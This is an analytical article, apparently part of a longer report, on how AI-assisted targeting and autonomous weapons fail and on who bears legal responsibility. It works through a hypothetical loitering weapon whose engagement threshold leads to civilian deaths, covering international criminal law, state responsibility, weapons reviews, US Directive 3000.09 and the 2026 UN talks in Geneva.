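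The next stage would have been a review of all the available intelligence to establish what had happened and how it affected the wider operation. The Jerusalem Post reported that nobody had ordered it by early July. One source said it could not run at the same time as the independent investigation. Another pointed to June 2025, when the Defense Intelligence Agency carried out such a review of earlier strikes on Iran. Its findings undercut President Trump's claim to have "obliterated" the country's nuclear capabilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. Analysts who remember that have a reason to avoid looking too closely for failures.

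Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes. In 970 the weapon hits its aim point, but in 20 of those the aim point is the wrong building. Staff who count only hits will report 97% success, study the 30 misses, and record the 20 strikes on wrong buildings as successes. Any software later trained on those records will learn from them. Even diligent staff could follow this process for years without finding the fault.

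Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that its leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. US forces had struck 13,000 targets within about a month, and the war was still going on in late November. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian harm, argued that it matters less whether a human or a machine decides than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can produce the same error faster. He added that militaries lack tools to prevent civilian harm because they seldom ask for them.

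The US military seems to know this. The targeting doctrine it revised in April covers civilian harm at greater length, and an appendix warns that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking or proactive communications", NDTV reported. Some targeting experts also want more automation, such as a routine check of each target against public maps, which would have been an easy way to look for a school.

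### Weapons that leave no record

A Tomahawk strike at least leaves a planning file, but a cheap attack drone without a data link may send nothing back before it destroys itself. A later inspection, like the one reported near Bakhmut, won't show whether the software misclassified a truck as a tank, what confidence score it assigned, or which objects it had already passed over.

A force can make up for some of this by keeping an exact copy of the software and settings it loaded into each weapon. If another aircraft films the attack, engineers can run the film through that copy and estimate what the weapon recognised, though the camera angle will differ. A short transmission from the weapon before impact would be better evidence, if it can carry a radio.

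Logs from weapons that can return when they find no target can be misleading. Suppose a force launches 100 of these weapons, 60 attack and are destroyed, and 40 return. The 40 surviving logs contain only decisions to hold fire, because any wrongful attacks were made by the 60 weapons that were destroyed. Engineers who relied on the surviving logs would conclude that the weapon was very restrained, and might well lower its threshold for attacking.

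## Who answers in law and policy when an objective was wrong?

A surviving log also matters in court, because the court has to connect a death to something a particular person or state did. How strong that connection must be depends on the kind of case.

Suppose an army hunts mobile rocket launchers with a weapon that circles over an area and attacks what it recognises. The contractor recommended an engagement threshold of 0.95. Its manual reported that one attack in 50 hit a civilian vehicle in trials at that setting, compared with one in ten at 0.75. A programme officer nonetheless approved every setting from 0.70 upwards. A brigade commander whose targets kept escaping chose 0.75 and sent the weapon over a farming valley. The operator who launched it could recall it for 20 minutes, until the data link dropped out. Ten minutes later, the weapon gave a lorry carrying irrigation pipes a score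 of 0.78, attacked it and killed nine farm workers.

Setting the threshold at 0.75 implies that a wrongful attack is three times as bad as a correct one is good, while setting it at 0.95 implies that it is 19 times as bad. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, but no treaty sets a threshold and states have never agreed on one. In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) count unsettled rules of this kind among the obstacles to holding a person or a state responsible.

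### Intent and knowledge

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), a crime ordinarily requires intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to act as they did, and must have either meant to cause the result or known that it would happen "in the ordinary course of events". In 2014 the court's appeals judges, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, took those words to mean virtual certainty.

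The brigade commander launched the weapon intentionally, but did so to destroy launchers, and could expect about one attack in ten to hit a civilian vehicle. A charge of intentionally attacking civilians would therefore probably fail. A charge of launching a disproportionate attack would probably fail too, because it requires knowledge that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive, and the commander didn't know about the lorry.

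If weapons at this setting make 40 attacks over a campaign, the chance that at least one hits a civilian vehicle is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 98.5%. The programme officer, who approved the setting for the entire army, could be almost certain that it would lead to attacks on civilian vehicles, while the commander of a single launch could not. It would be strange if this made the officer, who is far from the fighting, more likely to be guilty of a war crime than the commander. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reads the law as requiring intent tied to a specific attack, which would rule out combining the risks of many attacks. Any army that fires artillery for months also knows that it will kill some civilians by mistake, and prosecutors don't treat that knowledge as intent.

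However, if investigators find that the weapon attacks nearly every pipe-carrying lorry it detects, a commander who reads their report and launches over the same valley during planting season is much closer to virtual certainty.

### The dispute over recklessness

A person is reckless if they know of a serious risk and take it without good reason. That describes the brigade commander fairly well, so a conviction might depend on whether recklessness is enough. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that it was, when it convicted General Stanislav Galić over the sniping and shelling of civilians in Sarajevo. The Rome Statute's wording is stricter, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough to convict someone of attacking civilians at the ICC. Marta Bo examined this question in a 2021 article, and she and her colleagues later found in the Stockholm report that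 unpredictable weapons have revived the argument.

Including recklessness would suit these weapons, because the people who use them are more likely to take an unreasonable risk than to want civilians dead. Almost every attack carries some known risk to civilians, so a loose standard might turn honest mistakes into war crimes. But recklessness covers only unreasonable risks. A commander who used 0.95, checked the valley for farm traffic and still hit a lorry would have a good defence.

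The commander's most obvious fault was failing to take precautions, since a safer setting was available. Bo and colleagues point out that international law does not make this failure a crime in itself. The law also has no agreed definition of the war crime of indiscriminate attack, so the two charges that would fit best are the least developed.

The others are even less exposed to criminal liability. To convict someone of assisting a crime, the ICC must generally find that they acted for the purpose of making it easier, and the contractor warned the army about the risk. A war crime also needs a connection to an armed conflict, and a contractor may have finished work years before one began. The programme officer was careless about the range but did not want to harm anyone. The operator followed an order that did not look unlawful and saw nothing wrong before the link dropped out. The operator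 would be more exposed if they had seen the workers on the lorry, realised that the weapon was about to attack them and chosen not to recall it.

Human Rights Watch argues that operators are hard to convict for the unpredictable actions of a machine they cannot understand. In this case, though, the weapon's trials had predicted the error rate quite well. The obstacle to conviction is the mental element of the crime, and making the machine more transparent would not remove that obstacle.

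### A commander's duty over subordinates

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew, or in the circumstances should have known, about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, stop or report them. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than virtual certainty, so the article looks like a promising way to hold the brigade commander liable, who had the contractor's figures.

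But states wrote Article 28 for human subordinates. A weapon is equipment, not a member of the forces, and it can't commit a crime because it has no criminal state of mind. If no human subordinate committed a crime either, the commander isn't liable under this article. The Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, and they would probably be similarly cautious about stretching Article 28 to cover machines.

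The article can still apply to a more senior officer. If the brigade commander had learned about the pipe-carrying lorries and continued, and a court decided that this was a crime, a general who should have known about it and did not change the threshold could be liable for failing to stop it. Even so, Bo and colleagues think it remains unclear what a responsible chain of command looks like for these weapons, and when the conduct of designers or buyers would count as taking part in a crime.

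The ICC's jurisdiction is also limited. The United States, Russia and Israel have not joined, although the court can try their nationals for crimes committed on a member's territory.

### Discipline and damages

National military law covers lesser faults, such as negligence and dereliction of duty. After an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the US military disciplined 16 of its members. None faced criminal charges, and the military said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. The brigade commander could expect similar discipline, perhaps a reprimand or the loss of the command. The programme officer might not be disciplined at all unless a rule had required written reasons for the approved range.

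Victims' families could sue, but they would face serious obstacles. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the Aegis air defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States and companies involved in building Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims, largely because American law bars suits against the government over combat. The court extended similar protection to the companies.

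The Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* gives American contractors another defence. A contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers that it knew about but the government didn't. If the army were American, the contractor that warned about 0.75 would probably qualify. The defence makes some sense, because the army had the information and made the choice. But the army is immune too, so the families would get nothing from either.

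### When the state answers

A state is responsible when anyone whose conduct counts as its own breaches its international obligations. This includes its soldiers, even when they disobey orders. The claimant does not have to prove a guilty mind. It also does not have to establish whether the programme officer or the brigade commander was more at fault, because both acted for the state. The contractor's conduct usually does not count as the state's, but the army's decision to accept and use the product does.

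In the case of the lorry, the claim would be that the state failed to take feasible precautions. It looks strong, because the army could have used 0.95 instead of 0.75 and had figures for the difference. If the claim succeeded, the state would have to stop the breach, make full reparation and, where appropriate, guarantee that it won't happen again. A guarantee could mean withdrawing the 0.75 setting from every unit. Prosecuting the commander would not withdraw the setting, so the next commander could choose it again.

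The state must still have committed a breach, and Bo and colleagues note that it can be hard to decide whether an unintended incident is one. Suppose the contractor had honestly reported one error in 50 at 0.75 because nobody had thought to test farm lorries. If everyone had acted carefully on that figure, the state might owe nothing, which is the legal counterpart of the moral responsibility gap.

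Enforcement is also weak. In most cases the victims' own government has to bring the claim, the International Court of Justice needs both states' consent, and national courts usually give foreign states immunity for military acts. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over Flight 655, and the two governments settled in 1996, almost eight years after the plane was shot down. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability, and no court ever ruled on the decision to fire.

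In a 2016 article, *War Torts*, the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that states should pay for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, even if no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. The proposal builds on tort law, which makes people pay for harm without convicting them of a crime. Tort law grew during the Industrial Revolution as machines injured people whom nobody had meant to hurt. In 2022 Crootof extended the idea to all kinds of weapons and to civilian harm from lawful attacks, which would include harm caused when everyone had acted carefully.

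A war torts system would also give states a financial reason to choose better objectives, but low compensation could have the opposite effect. Suppose a destroyed launcher is worth $5 million to the army and compensation is $250,000 per death. Killing the nine workers would cost it $2.25 million. An army that counted only money would attack whenever the probability that the target was a launcher exceeded 2.25/(5 + 2.25), or about 0.31, far below the threshold used when the workers were killed. Compensation would therefore have to supplement the rules on verification and precautions, and Crootof presents war torts as an addition to criminal law.

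### Legal review before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

The duty arises during study, development and purchase, when the objective is still easy to change. A reviewer of the launcher-hunting weapon could have asked for the error rate at each setting and refused to clear any setting below 0.90. A reviewer who examined only the contractor's recommended setting would in effect have cleared a different weapon, because the one that flew over the valley used another setting.

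Article 36 covers "new" weapons, but states disagree about when a modified weapon counts as new. Moving the threshold from 0.95 to 0.75 changes one number in a settings file but makes an attack on a civilian vehicle five times as likely. The commander needs no new review if the first one covered the whole range of thresholds. Otherwise, there is a good argument that the change calls for another review, because it alters the weapon's expected effects.

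A retrained classifier is harder to judge, because the stated objective stays the same. Suppose the old version attacked 20 of 1,000 civilian vehicles in a standard test, including 2 of the 50 lorries carrying pipes. After retraining, it attacks 22, including 15 of those lorries. The risk to one group of farmers is now more than seven times as high, but a reviewer who looks only at the total would see little change and no reason for a new review.

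The Geneva experts' draft of December 2025 proposed reviewing changes with "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wanted to delete "significant" because it would let states excuse too many changes. Yet some programmes change their software constantly, as the X-62A's did, and a full legal review of each change would bring those programmes to a halt. It would be more practical to run automatic tests after every change, with separate results for vulnerable groups, and send the weapon back to lawyers if any result crossed a limit the lawyers had set in advance.

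### What the American directive requires

Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify what level is appropriate, and this can differ between a ship's missile defence and a weapon that searches a valley. The directive also requires people who authorise or operate a weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

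The exemption for supervised defences like the imaginary ship's would not cover the launcher-hunting weapon. Senior officials would have to approve it before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. An earlier approval does not cover a weapon whose algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets have changed so much that it is fundamentally different. Smaller changes after operational testing still require new tests of its safety features.

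These rules would apply more reliably to a retrained classifier than to the commander's choice of 0.75, because a change within a range that senior officials have approved is ordinary use. The directive therefore relies mostly on whoever sets the range, and on the approving officials understanding what 0.70 means for people on the ground.

The directive is also only policy, so it gives the farm workers' families no legal claim, and the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update by September, but no new edition had appeared publicly by early December. The Pentagon may have finished one without publishing it, as it did with its revised targeting doctrine.

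### What governments agreed in Geneva

On the night of 4 September 2026, government experts in Geneva adopted by consensus a set of "elements" for a possible international instrument. They had worked for most of three years from a text that the chair kept revising. The version of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contained several provisions on objectives:

- On responsibility, it repeated the principle of 2019 and added that states "must ensure individual accountability" and investigate incidents that may have broken the law.
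- On limits, it named "types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements".
- On changes by the weapon itself, mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention", including through learning during a mission.
- On changes by people, it called for the review of significant modifications.

The final version is weaker. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes, and that the text lost its references to ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had already removed a paragraph against making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" and that "should" risked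 weakening existing duties.

At a preparatory meeting the following week, France said the adopted text lacked legal review of modified systems and limits on a system's power to alter its own mission parameters, according to a machine transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The American delegate agreed that the group had run out of time to settle when and how states should review modifications. Türkiye was still commenting on a paragraph about mission parameters hours before the adoption, so the experts seem to have cut or weakened that paragraph very late.

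In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the elements in the text still include measures on responsibility and accountability, and a requirement for control and human judgment. The definition would cover the launcher-hunting weapon, because he said in another United Nations transcript that choosing only a class of targets does not exclude a weapon from it.

But the elements would not do much for the farm workers' families. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that they create no new obligations. The final report "does little more than reiterate existing International Humanitarian Law", according to a post on Articles of War, a law blog at West Point. Castellanos-Jankiewicz complains that the report assigns no responsibility to the companies that build these systems. For this case, the most serious omission is probably the dropped reference to reliability, which could have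 given a reviewer grounds to question a setting that went wrong one time in ten.

### How far apart the governments are

Governments disagree less about human control than their slogans suggest. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the last week of talks, records the ICRC's view that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, but does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon itself. Israel said that people can exercise judgment through design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. Singapore objected to a proposal that people remain able to act on their judgment throughout an operation, because an air defence crew may have only seconds. Bangladesh warned that indirect control must not become "merely remote or procedural".

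All of them could therefore accept a weapon that works from objectives set in advance, but they disagree on how tightly international law should restrict those objectives.

Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions, wants each state to choose its own forms of control, and argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. The United States wants to work out in more detail how existing law applies. It asked for several more years of talks, with specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. It says any instrument would need this technical work, but it also opposed moving quickly to binding rules.

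The ICRC wants binding rules that go beyond existing law. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Such objects stay military, unlike a bus that carries soldiers in the morning and may be civilian again by the afternoon. The restriction would have ruled out the reported target in Zaporizhzhia, a petrol station. It would not have saved the farm workers, because the weapon mistook the lorry for a rocket launcher, which is military by nature.

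Human Rights Watch reported that by September, 76 states supported negotiating a treaty, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. Austria told the preparatory meeting that another mandate limited to discussion would not resolve the open issues. Panama suggested that five days of meetings would be enough if the talks were just going to continue as before.

The review conference ended early on 21 November after five days. About 100 countries had backed binding rules within a short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure also forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. The states agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations refused the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop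 international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews reports that the experts now have two years to develop it and recommend whether it should be binding. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to immediate treaty negotiations.

Decisions under the convention need consensus, so a single state can block a treaty in 2028 as well. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did. In October, a General Assembly committee approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. But the United States and Russia stayed out of both earlier treaties. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned that moving the talks could deepen divisions. A treaty made without the main producers could bind its members sooner, but it would not cover many of the weapons that worry them.

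### Duties and consequences

For now, the duties come from existing law and national policy. Applied to the launcher-hunting weapon, they divide up as follows.

| Task | Who must do it | What follows if they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Set the objective | The government and programme office choose the target types and permitted range. The commander chooses the setting, area and time. | The state must make reparation if the failure leads to a breach. Individuals risk discipline, or prosecution if they intended the harm or were virtually certain of it. Recklessness is in dispute. |
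| Approve it | States that have joined Additional Protocol I must carry out a legal review. In the United States, senior officials must also approve the weapon under Directive 3000.09, unless it is exempt or they receive a waiver. | A state that skips a required review breaks the protocol even if nobody dies. An American official who ignores the directive breaks policy and risks discipline, but victims gain no claim. |
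| Monitor it | The commander and operator must do what is feasible to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The state must investigate possible war crimes. | Individuals risk discipline, or prosecution if they knew of a crime and let it continue. Superiors may be liable under Article 28 if a subordinate committed a crime. The state is responsible for any breach. |
| Revise it | The commander can change a setting within the approved range. The programme office must change the range or have the contractor retrain the software. American policy requires new tests, and sometimes new approval. | The state must end a continuing breach and may have to guarantee that it won't recur. Anyone who keeps using an objective with a known fault will find it harder to plead ignorance. |
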